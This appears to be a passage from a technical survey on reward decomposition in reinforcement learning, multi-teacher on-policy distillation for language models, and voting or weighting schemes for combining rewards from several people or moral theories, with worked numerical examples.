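Egocentric values are, however, easy to learn. In a separate test on a five-by-five grid with five fruits, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the values of 1,000 positions. The optimal return depends on the best order for collecting all the fruits, while the egocentric value is the sum of the fruits' rewards, each discounted by distance. The optimal return led to much better play when predictions were perfect, but the egocentric values did better with networks trained on so few examples. Predicting each fruit's value separately sped up learning further. The performance of the egocentric values fell sharply when the discount factor came close to 1, as one would expect from attractors.

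### Ms. Pac-Man

Two months after the first version of the Pac-Boy paper, much the same team applied the idea to a full Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system (HRA) that learns a separate value function for each part of the reward and adds them up. Its basic form uses egocentric planning, but agnostic planning worked better on a small fruit-collecting task, and the researchers used it for Ms. Pac-Man.

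In this version, the advisers learn a value function for each position the agent discovers on the game's four maps, which measures how readily random moves would lead there. There are close to 1,800 of these value functions, each with about 1,000 states, whereas the whole game has about 10⁷⁷. To value an object, the system multiplies the value function for the object's current position by a number, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost. A moving ghost therefore needs no value function of its own.

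| Player | Score from a fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given separate images of the objects | 2,423 | 589 |

The low score of A3C, a standard deep-learning method, shows that separating the objects on the screen wasn't enough to explain HRA's success. But HRA also had a lot of built-in knowledge about the game, including what each kind of object was worth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

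The team also reached the game's maximum score of 999,990 by adding a component that recorded successful sequences of moves and replayed them. This works only because the game always starts the same way.

HRA had the same trouble with ghosts as agnostic planning in Pac-Boy. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then began to fall, because the ghosts' values outweighed those of the last few pellets. The balance between points and safety unintentionally depended on how many pellets were left. Van Seijen and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the combined value of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, and changing the ghosts' multiplier from −1,000 to −10.

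### Using separate values to find faults

Separate values can also show why an agent chose one action over another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the two actions' Q-values for each part of the reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game with one reward component for a gopher and another for the ground. The gopher Q-value is 0.396 higher for moving left than for moving left while firing, and the ground Q-value is 0.047 lower. The agent moves left without firing because the gopher difference outweighs the ground difference.

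When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues report only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, that set contains only the gopher component.

These explanations are reliable only if each value describes what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the egocentric form of HRA on a small grid containing cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent stopped next to a treasure worth 15 and walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold component had a positive value only for other actions, after which the agent could still collect gold. The treasure component's value for those actions was only 1% lower than for taking the treasure immediately, because it was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure next. Together, these values kept the agent in an attractor. When the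 update used the aggregator's choice instead, agents learned the best policy, and their separate values were almost exactly right.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) checked that, in a highway-driving task, HRA learned about as well as an agent with a single reward. This is reassuring about the agent's driving, but it doesn't show that the separate values are accurate enough to explain that driving.

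Juozapaitis and colleagues also found faults in agents that performed well. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, shaping rewards for things like low speed almost entirely determined the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most. The total Q-value alone would not have revealed this. In the egocentric agent, some components that could only be penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced these to small errors from the training algorithm that later updates amplified.

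MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), extended the approach to agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. As in empathic planning, each component's value assumes that the agent will follow its overall policy. They also measured each component's *influence*, which is how much one step of policy improvement would change if the designer removed that component. Influence depends on how steeply the component's value changes with the action, so a component can have a large value but almost no influence if the agent receives that reward whatever it does.

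They describe three faults and their remedies:

1. After a successful touchdown in Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat while the true value rose. The simulator waits before paying the reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. Adding a measure of the time since the spacecraft stopped made the predictions much more accurate.
2. The predicted value of the crash penalty was sometimes positive. Forcing it to stay at or below zero made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.
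3. A two-legged robot learning to walk over obstacles often stood still. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training. Starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it gradually to 1 led to much more forward progress early on.

Learning many values is harder than learning one. A simple version of this method did worse than the ordinary algorithm, but a version with two corrections did slightly better on average across eight tasks. The separate values can also help in choosing weights, because they show how the current policy would score under new weights, though not what the agent would do after training with them.

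### Later uses

Reward decomposition has become a common way to explain agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six studies that combine it with other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits predictions by future time step instead, which shows when each expected reward would arrive as well as what it is for.

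Other researchers still use separate values mainly to improve learning, and often update them all using the same next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a 2020 method called RD², which resembles HRA except that it updates every component using the next action with the highest total value. The same change removes attractors in empathic planning.

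In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train real robots using one value for completing the task and another for grasping the object. They argue that each value is easier to learn from noisy camera images than a single total would be. Their system succeeded at picking up and placing a banana 90% of the time and a tennis ball 80% of the time, compared with 60% for both with a leading earlier system. It also trains the arm and gripper controllers together, so the separate values may not be the only cause of these gains. The grasping reward combines potential-based shaping with a penalty for switching the gripper. The shaping theorem doesn't cover that penalty, so it could change the best policy.

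Separate values can also reveal conflicts during training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calculates a separate policy update for each reward component. When two updates point in opposing directions, the method removes the part of the lower-priority update that opposes the higher-priority one, so the designer has to rank the components as well as define them.

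Systems with separate values can still have trouble with high discount factors. *FAST-Q* (2025) describes a method that learns from recorded data. The method couldn't be trained with a discount factor above 0.7, which the paper lists as a drawback of splitting the Q-values. Attractors may not be the reason, since learning several values at once is harder anyway.

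## One language model taught by six specialist models

A developer can train a separate language model for each skill and then pass all the skills on to a single student, instead of training one model on several rewards at once. A common method in 2026 is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), an early account from the Chinese company Xiaomi, presents it as a remedy for the "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes another worse.

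Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe three stages:

1. The developer trains a general model on examples of good answers and saves a copy, called a checkpoint.
2. Several copies of this checkpoint each go through further training in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. These become the specialists, and their training then stops.
3. The student starts from the same checkpoint. It answers a question, and a router sends the answer to the specialist for that kind of question. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards that specialist's at every position in the answer.

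Because the student writes the answers, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. A student that only copied the specialists' answers would rarely meet those situations in training.

Ma and colleagues tested the method in three domains on a model with 30 billion parameters. The student recovered 93.7% of the specialists' gains, compared with 88.2% for reinforcement learning on all three domains together. On Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven tests.

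### What the loss rewards

Let p(v) be the student's probability for token v at some position, and q(v) the specialist's. Training reduces the *reverse KL divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all tokens v.

The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly, and large when the student gives a lot of probability to tokens that the specialist gives little. Suppose the specialist gives two good tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, and a bad one 0.01. A student that always writes the first token has a loss of 0.69, while one that chooses evenly among the three has a loss of 0.91, because a third of its probability goes to the bad token.

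Swapping p and q gives the forward KL divergence, which ranks these students in the opposite order. The first student's loss becomes infinite because it never writes the second good token, while the other student's loss is 0.36. Reverse KL therefore favors a student that concentrates on answers the specialist is likely to give, even if it drops other likely answers.

A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with log q − log p as its advantage. If the student gave that token a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 40%, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 5%, the advantage is −1.39.

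This loss does not measure whether the answer is right. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes routing each question to exactly one of twelve specialists, counts this as a benefit because without a separate reward for success, there is no weight to balance and no reward for the student to exploit. But the student can also learn a specialist's mistakes.

### How answer length sets hidden weights

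The loss above applies to one position, so the developer must choose how to average it. Many systems average over all the tokens in a batch. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) notes that a domain's share of the loss can then differ from its share of the questions, because long answers contain more tokens.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, give the average answer lengths for six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. With equal numbers of questions, the lengths imply these weights:

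| Specialist | Tokens per answer | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 5,500 | 30% |
| Agentic business tasks | 5,400 | 30% |
| Instruction following | 2,800 | 15% |
| Business understanding | 2,000 | 11% |
| Domain reasoning | 1,300 | 7% |
| Perception | 1,100 | 6% |
| All six | 18,100 | 100% |

In agentic tasks, the model uses tools over several turns. General reasoning gets five times the weight of perception, although nobody chose that ratio.

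The imbalance can be much larger. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a student on mathematics, programming and instruction following. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the questions but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens while the others averaged about 10,500. Equalising the tokens by sampling alone would take about 26 instruction-following questions for every mathematics question.

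Liang and colleagues instead weight the teachers equally:

L = (1/|R|) Σₖ (1/|Bₖ|) Σₓ (1/|Tₓ|) Σₜ ℓ(x, t).

Here ℓ(x, t) is the loss at position t in the answer to question x, Tₓ is the set of positions in that answer, Bₖ is the set of questions for teacher k, and R is the set of teachers. The formula averages over the tokens in each answer, then over each teacher's answers, then over teachers. Each perception token now counts about five times as much as a general-reasoning token. Ma and colleagues average within each answer and then over all answers, which gives the same result if every teacher has the same number of questions.

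Domains with equal weights can still influence the student unequally, because a token has more effect when the student and specialist disagree about it. When Gao and colleagues gave each domain a third of the token weight, instruction following began with 48.7% of the total training signal and fell to about 9% within 25 steps, as the student caught up with that specialist. Giving more weight to domains with small remaining gaps between student and specialist made training collapse at step 74, so they gave more weight to domains with large gaps instead. With these changes and a fix for outdated student probabilities, the student recovered 83.4% of the specialists' gains, up from 35.6%.

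### The Kuaishou experiment

Liang and colleagues started from a general model that could read text, images and video. They trained six copies of it as specialists, each first on a large set of example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They then compared ways of combining the six specialists into one student model. In the plain method, the student starts from the general model, the questions are chosen at random, and the loss is averaged over all tokens.

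| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Plain method | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 73.37 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 60.68 | 62.90 |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.90 | 74.56 | 69.26 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 81.51 | 80.90 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 75.87 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 66.34 | 68.80 |
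| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 71.17 | 73.57 |

The plain method recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain and left the model's score on agentic tasks below where it started. The full recipe recovered 97.0% and beat the perception specialist. These percentages make small differences look large, because the specialists' average gain was only 3.57 points. The drop on agentic tasks alone lowered the plain method's recovery by 17 percentage points. Four of the six skills were tested only on Kuaishou's private benchmarks, so outsiders can't repeat those measurements.

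The recipe makes five changes to the plain method:

1. The student starts from an average of the general model's parameters and those of all six specialists.
2. It trains on questions that a specialist answers better than the general model does, and later tries again at the ones it got wrong.
3. Every teacher has equal weight in the loss.
4. A frozen copy of the averaged starting model serves as a seventh teacher.
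5. A short final stage works on any skill that still lags.

Before the final stage, recovery was 91.3%. Liang and colleagues removed one part at a time from this version:

| Version | Recovery |
|---|---|
| All of the first four changes | 91.3% |
| Averaging over all tokens | 60.7% |
| No frozen copy as a teacher | 60.8% |
| Starting from the general model | 71.4% |
| Random questions | 77.4% |
| No second attempts at failed questions | 85.3% |

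No single part accounts for the whole improvement. The losses from the first four removals add up to 94.9 percentage points, but the gap between this version and the plain method is only 61.3. The parts must therefore depend on one another, so the losses don't measure separate contributions.

Choosing questions so that each specialist supplied the same number of tokens raised the plain method's recovery from 30.0% to 69.2%. A method that starts from merged specialists and keeps adjusting their contributions reached 79.8%, so balance and a better starting point both help a great deal without the rest of the recipe. Changing the loss from reverse KL to forward KL cut recovery from 91.3% to 44.6%.

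The final stage dealt with general reasoning, which had reached only 76.76. The researchers averaged the general reasoning specialist's parameters into the student again and trained for ten more updates. General reasoning rose to 78.90, while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by a little under one point.

### Why agentic tasks got worse

Agentic tasks had long answers, so token averaging gave them the largest share of the weight, and that share grew during training. A small share of the tokens therefore can't explain why their score fell. When Liang and colleagues put token averaging back into their own recipe, the agentic score again fell below its starting point, to 71.28. When they averaged over tokens only within each specialist's set of answers, it stayed at 74.35. The harm seems to come from giving agentic tasks as a group too much weight, rather than from a few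 very long answers within the group.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from another team at Kuaishou, suggests a mechanism. As the student writes a long answer, it can drift into text unlike anything the specialist saw in training, which makes the specialist's probabilities unreliable. Giving long answers more weight would then give these unreliable probabilities more influence. But general reasoning also had long answers, and the plain method improved it slightly. Agentic tasks may have been more vulnerable because their specialist was only 1.66 points better than the starting model, so there was little benefit to offset any errors. Agentic tasks may also rely on skills such as instruction following, which lost weight to the longer answers.

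### Abilities that no specialist covers

Suppose the general model can translate poetry, but none of the specialists teaches this skill. No training question tests it, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model keeps it. Training can still change it, because every skill uses the same parameters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a teacher affects abilities far outside the domain of its training questions.

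This is the reason for the frozen copy, or *self-teacher*. On some questions, the student learns to match its own starting probabilities, which limits how far it can move. Liang and colleagues credit the idea to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which an earlier checkpoint of the student taught the areas no specialist covered. In their recipe, the self-teacher supervised about a sixth of the new questions, chosen from ones the general model could already answer. The student's divergence from its starting point levelled off at about 0.12 with the self-teacher, but rose past 0.3 without it and was still rising. However, doubling the self-teacher's weight cut recovery by 9 points.

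The experiment is weaker evidence about abilities that no specialist covers. The self-teacher's questions came from the same six domains as the specialists' questions, and the recovery rate measures only those six skills. General reasoning suffered most without the self-teacher, falling to 73.09, below its starting score. The results show that the self-teacher protected skills the specialists were teaching. Testing whether it also protects other skills, such as poetry translation, would require a separate benchmark.

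Other developers repair the damage separately. *Intern-Med* (2026) describes a medical model that gets a short stage of general and mathematical training after distillation. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) alternates between updates that recover general abilities and updates that preserve the specialist ones. This method is designed for cases where the available questions only partly cover the lost abilities.

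### When merging is enough

The averaged starting model is an example of *model merging*, which combines models' parameters without any training. A more flexible version, task arithmetic, adds a chosen fraction of each specialist's change to the general model:

θ = θ₀ + Σ αₖ (φₖ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the general model's parameters, φₖ for those of specialist k, and αₖ for the fraction.

Merging can be enough when the specialists have stayed close to the general model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, where each specialist was trained by reinforcement learning in one domain, merging by task arithmetic recovered 71.7% of the gains, twice as much as plain distillation but less than their improved method. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, report that simple merging can recover specialists' skills in minutes on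 ordinary processors. Merging worked less well for smaller models and for tasks that interfered more with one another. They also found that carefully tuned training on the specialists' own correct answers is a viable alternative to multi-teacher distillation, which used 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours.

The Kuaishou specialists had moved much further from the general model, and the best merge recovered only 42.3% of the gain. Liang and colleagues measured the distance by counting how many of the 32 most likely next tokens each specialist shared with the general model. The overlap was 85.5% for the perception specialist but 68.8% for the general reasoning specialist. A plain average of seven models includes only a seventh of each specialist's change. That was enough to recover 74% of the gain in business understanding. General reasoning improved only when the parameters were nearly those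 of its specialist, so the average left it worse than before.

Merging can give distillation a better start, even where merging alone isn't enough. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) weighted five specialists equally. Plain distillation raised the tool-use score only from 5.3 to 7.9, while the tool-use specialist scored 66.7. Adding part of the lagging specialists' changes every 25 updates raised the score to 69.3. Making all the same additions at the start gave 57.0, and making them all at the end gave 10.5.

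The form of the advice may also have limited the tool-use score. Kim and colleagues used only the probability of the token the student wrote. Liang and colleagues ran plain distillation with the same five specialists, but compared 32 likely tokens and grouped the rest together. Their tool-use score reached 52.6.

How much it helps to balance the specialists may also depend on the starting point. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists in image and text tasks. The merged model scored 67.6 before any distillation, about the same as the general model after 200 updates. Starting from the merged model, 50 updates with ordinary token averaging closed 67% of the remaining gap to the specialists, while the more elaborate method of Gao and colleagues closed 27%. This conflicts with the Kuaishou result, where token averaging hurt performance even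 from a merged start. Differences in answer length, or in how far the specialists had moved, could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

### Two industrial designs

The KAT-Coder report and *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describe different versions of the method.

| | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Five, mostly for programming and tool use | Seven, from mathematics to chat |
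| Student's start | General model, after practice on the specialists' answers | General model |
| Specialist's advice | Its probabilities for all tokens | Its probability for the token the student wrote |
| Long answers | Less weight where student and specialist diverge | No such adjustment |
| Self-teacher | None described | None |

KAT-Coder's training is designed to address drift. At each position, the training program compares the two models' most likely tokens and reduces that position's weight if they share few of them. If the overlap stays too low for long enough, the program ignores the rest of the answer. To keep this from removing long tasks from training, each batch has a fixed mix of answer lengths. The loss is summed over tokens without dividing by answer length, so long answers count for more unless the program ignores their later tokens.

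Motif 3's simpler signal takes much less memory. The Solar Open 2 report estimates that a specialist's full probabilities take up about 26 gigabytes for one small batch, while Motif 3 needs one number per token. Liang and colleagues lost 18.7 points of recovery when they reduced their signal to one number, and Chang and colleagues also found that a single number worked worse. But the KAT-Coder and Motif reports mainly compare their finished models with rival models. Those scores don't show how much of each specialist's skill the student kept, so we can't tell from them which design is better.

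Motif 3's final training stage has no rewards, so the trade-offs are set earlier, when the specialists are trained. Its developers split 13 kinds of automatically graded task among six specialists, because combining unrelated rewards in one training run can make separate failures affect each other. They still had to set the relative values of different outcomes within a specialist. The specialist for long documents received 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer, and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving partial answers aside, guessing earns more on average than declining when the chance of being right is above one third. The student learns this approach to guessing from the specialist's probabilities, without receiving the rewards itself.

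### What routing avoids and what it leaves open

Routing picks a teacher based on the type of question, so no answer is scored on a sum of conflicting rewards, and the student can't gain an easy reward in place of a hard one during distillation. Past rewards don't affect the choice of teacher, so an early lucky success can't make that choice permanent.

But routing doesn't remove the competition between specialists. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* describes an experiment that varied how many questions went to each of two teachers while keeping the total fixed. On each benchmark, the student moved towards whichever teacher had more questions, even if the other teacher was responsible for the benchmark's domain. The mix of questions therefore acts as another set of weights.

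A question can also fall within two specialists' areas. For example, someone might ask Motif 3 in Korean about a long document that doesn't contain the answer. The long-document specialist learned that declining is better than guessing wrong. The chat specialist's Korean training gave no reward for failing to answer and the highest reward for replies of 512 to 1,023 tokens. The router picks one of them, so the student gets no feedback from the other on that answer.

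One possible remedy is to vary the teacher from one answer to the next. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that draws a teacher separately for each answer, though its routing rule still depends on task type. If a rule did alternate between two specialists on the same question, the student would learn a compromise that nobody had chosen. For example, one specialist might give probabilities of 80% to answering, 1% to declining and 19% to asking for more information, while the other gives 1%, 80% and 19%. The average reverse KL is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the square root of the product of the specialists' probabilities, which gives 24%, 24% and 52%. The student would then usually ask for more information, which might be sensible here, although each specialist would do so only 19% of the time.

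*MOPD-Router* (2026) lets several specialists supervise different tokens of one answer. In one example, the mathematics specialist had the most influence during a calculation, the programming specialist during a check in Python, and the instruction-following specialist around the formatting. Choosing the mixture of specialists for each token scored 3.62 and 1.97 points higher in two comparisons than using one mixture for the whole answer. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) keeps one main teacher but uses the other teachers to limit updates that would work against them. It found that disagreement between teachers was associated with conflicting updates.

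Gao and colleagues saw much less reason to involve several teachers. In their experiment, the specialists most and least favourable to a token differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Replacing the assigned specialist with an average of all three wherever they roughly agreed lowered the total score by 0.83 points. But each question was labelled as mathematics, programming or instruction following, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions that need two specialists.

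## Several people or moral theories with different goals

A developer who owns all the specialist models can decide how much each should count, but when an agent serves several people, each of them has a claim on it, and their rewards may have no common unit. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) gives the example of a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident rewards the system by turning a dial.

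Suppose one resident gives a reward of 3 for a film and 0 for the news, and another gives 0 for the film and 2 for the news. A system that adds the rewards shows the film. If the second resident starts giving twice as much for everything, the system shows the news, by 4 to 3, although nobody's taste has changed. Residents who notice this will increase the rewards they give.

Normalising each reward, as GDPO does for language models, would remove the difference in units, but an agent that maximises the sum can still neglect somebody. In one of Shelton's tests, two loops meet at a junction, and two people each reward trips round a different loop. An agent that maximises the sum can circle one loop forever, because alternating would not increase its total reward.

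Maximising the smaller reward instead of the sum avoids this neglect. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, describes a delivery truck that serves two clients under this rule. As in the rule's earlier example, the truck has to remember its past rewards. But taking the minimum also requires a common unit, which deliveries have, unlike dials.

### Equal votes instead of added rewards

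Shelton gives every source of reward the same total vote. In each state x, source s has an effort α_s(x) and a vote v_s(x, a) for each action. A source's effort adds up to 1 over all states, and its votes in a state add up to 1 over the actions. The policy is the average vote, weighted by effort:

π(x, a) = Σ α_s(x) v_s(x, a) / Σ α_s(x), summed over the sources s.

The agent votes on behalf of every source. It tries different policies, records each source's rewards, and estimates which policy would give each source the most reward and which states matter most for that source. It then adjusts the votes until they reach a Nash equilibrium between the sources.

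In another test, an agent picks up cargo at a loading point and can deliver it to any of three delivery points, each with its own source of reward. At the central junction, the agent can't tell whether it is carrying cargo, so it has to choose at random. The ideal split for each source is half the trips to the loading point and half to that source's delivery point. In equilibrium, each source puts a quarter of its vote on loading and three quarters on its own delivery point, so the agent visits all four places equally often. If one source leaves, the agent recalculates the votes without further learning and visits the remaining three places equally often.

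Both sources put most of their effort into one state, the junction of the two loops. The agent picks a loop at random there and then completes it quickly. Averaging the two ideal policies would have worked much worse, because those policies go in opposite directions in most states and the agent would have moved back and forth near the junction.

Shelton's claim that no source could do better by lying about its rewards is true only if the other votes stay fixed. Suppose one delivery source also rewards arrivals without cargo. The agent infers that this source values only visits to its own delivery point, and puts the source's whole vote there. The other two sources still reward only arrivals with cargo, so the share of each one's vote that goes to loading rises from a quarter to a third. The agent then goes to the lying source's delivery point on a third of its trips and to each of the other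 three places on two ninths. A delivery requires a trip to the loading point followed by one to the delivery point, so the lying source's deliveries rise from 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.3% of trips to 2/9 × 1/3 = 7.4%. Deliveries for each of the other two sources fall to 4.9%.

### Moral theories weighted by credence

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) apply a similar principle to moral theories. Their main examples are *utilitarianism*, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, and *deontology*, which judges them by rules and often treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, the degree of belief that it is right.

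The fixed ethical weight described earlier assumed a single agreed ethical reward. With several theories, the obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results. This requires a common scale for the rewards, which may not exist. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards. They tested two voting rules.

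In *Nash voting*, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and a voting policy is trained for each theory to use those votes to advance its goals. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

In *variance voting*, the agent calculates the votes from each theory's Q-values, which assume that the agent will follow the combined policy. It chooses the action with the highest

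Σ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values in the state, and σᵢ² is the variance of its Q-values across actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. This resembles adding advisers' Q-values, except that each theory's values first go onto a common scale.

The tests are versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent switches it to a track where it will hit one. Under utilitarianism, these outcomes are worth −X and −1. Under deontology, doing nothing is worth 0 and switching is worth −1, because switching causes the harm.

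Nash voting ignores the stakes here. Both theories use their whole budget on the action they prefer, so the one with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. Variance voting does take the stakes into account. Suppose X is equally often 2 and 10, and each episode consists of one decision. The utilitarian preference for switching is then 1 or 9 units, with σ = 3.2, while the deontological preference against it is always 1 unit, with σ = 0.5. The agent switches at X = 2 only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 86%, but at X = 10 a credence above 42% is enough. The variance must be averaged over states, because an agent that normalised each decision separately would also ignore the stakes.

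In a second test, which adds a compromise option, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The last column gives the variance-voting scores when credences are equal and X is always 10.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

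Under variance voting, the agent switches for any utilitarian credence between 23% and 88%. Under Nash voting, it never switches, apart from minor artefacts, because neither theory ranks switching first and the stronger theory can force its top-ranked option.

Both flaws partly depend on how much information the theories have. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single voting budget for both, the theories saved votes if the first had low stakes. When each theory trained without information about which opponent it faced, Nash voting sometimes reached the compromise. But training was often unstable, and in some cases there may be no stable equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a theory could gain by creating crises that exhaust its rival's budget, though they didn't test this.

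Variance voting has a different weakness, which appears when the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that neither theory wants, valued at −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology. When X is 10, adding this option raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to switch, from 50% to 77%. Doomsday increases the variance of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological values, which shrinks utilitarianism's preference between the other two options. Nash voting was unaffected. Removing doomsday before the vote would work here, but Ecoffet and Lehman know of no general way to remove such options.

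Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. By Arrow's theorem, unless one voter dictates the result, a deterministic voting rule can't guarantee both that it never picks an option everyone likes less than another and that adding an unchosen option never changes the winner. Variance voting meets the first condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets only the second, but they have no proof.

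### Parties who expect different things

People who share an agent may also disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives it all to Alice when it is red and all to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement before the robot sees the cake.

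Critch proves that any Pareto-optimal policy has to shift priority in this way. With starting weights w₁ and w₂, the policy must maximise, after observations o,

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o].

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first party gave to those observations, E₁ is an average under that party's beliefs, and U₁ is its utility. The proof lets the robot choose between policies at random, so the set of achievable expected utilities is convex and each point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. When each party's expected utility is split up by observation, each term is multiplied by the probability that party gave to the observation.

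If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

When the disagreement is milder, the robot takes longer to favour one person. If each is only 60% sure, one red cake gives Alice a weight of 60%. Giving her the whole cake then scores 18, so the robot still splits it. If they regard the colours of successive cakes as independent and the second is also red, her weight rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%. Giving her the whole cake now scores 20.8, so the robot does that.

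Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the rule becomes the weighted sum recommended by the economist John Harsanyi.

Alice gets priority because she and Bob made what amounts to a bet that each expected to win, not because her success makes her more deserving. This is consistent with the earlier point that past reliability is no guide to whose interest should count for more. Alice and Bob can't both be right about their chances, and if the two colours are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, compared with 20 from splitting every cake.

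The theorem also assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It doesn't determine which starting weights are fair, since a robot that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too. Critch and Russell add that the parties must still be willing to honour the agreement after their bets are settled.

Critch warns that parties can also gain by misstating their beliefs. Suppose Bob is 90% sure of green, as before, but Alice is only 60% sure of red. If she is honest, the robot gives each colour's cake to whoever expected that colour, so she expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to be 50% sure of red, she still gets the whole red cake, but the robot now splits a green one. By her true beliefs, she then expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

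### How exaggeration pays

People can also misstate what they want. Suppose Alice and Bob report their utilities for four options, and an agent picks the option with the highest total.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total if Alice reports 0 for option 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

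Honest reports lead to option 2. By hiding her liking for the compromise, Alice gets option 1 and gains 0.4, while Bob loses 0.5.

Limiting reports to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent her from lying, since her false report stays within it. Variance voting doesn't either. With equal weights, option 2 beats option 1 by 1.17 to 0.85 if she is honest, but option 1 wins with 1.16 if she lies. A program can calculate a moral theory's Q-values, but it has to rely on people to report their own.

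Bob can retaliate by reporting 0 for option 1, which leaves options 1 and 3 tied at 1.0. If a coin toss decides, Alice averages 0.5 and Bob 0.65, so both do worse than if they had been honest. Alice would then have done better by telling the truth, so her best report depends on what Bob reports.

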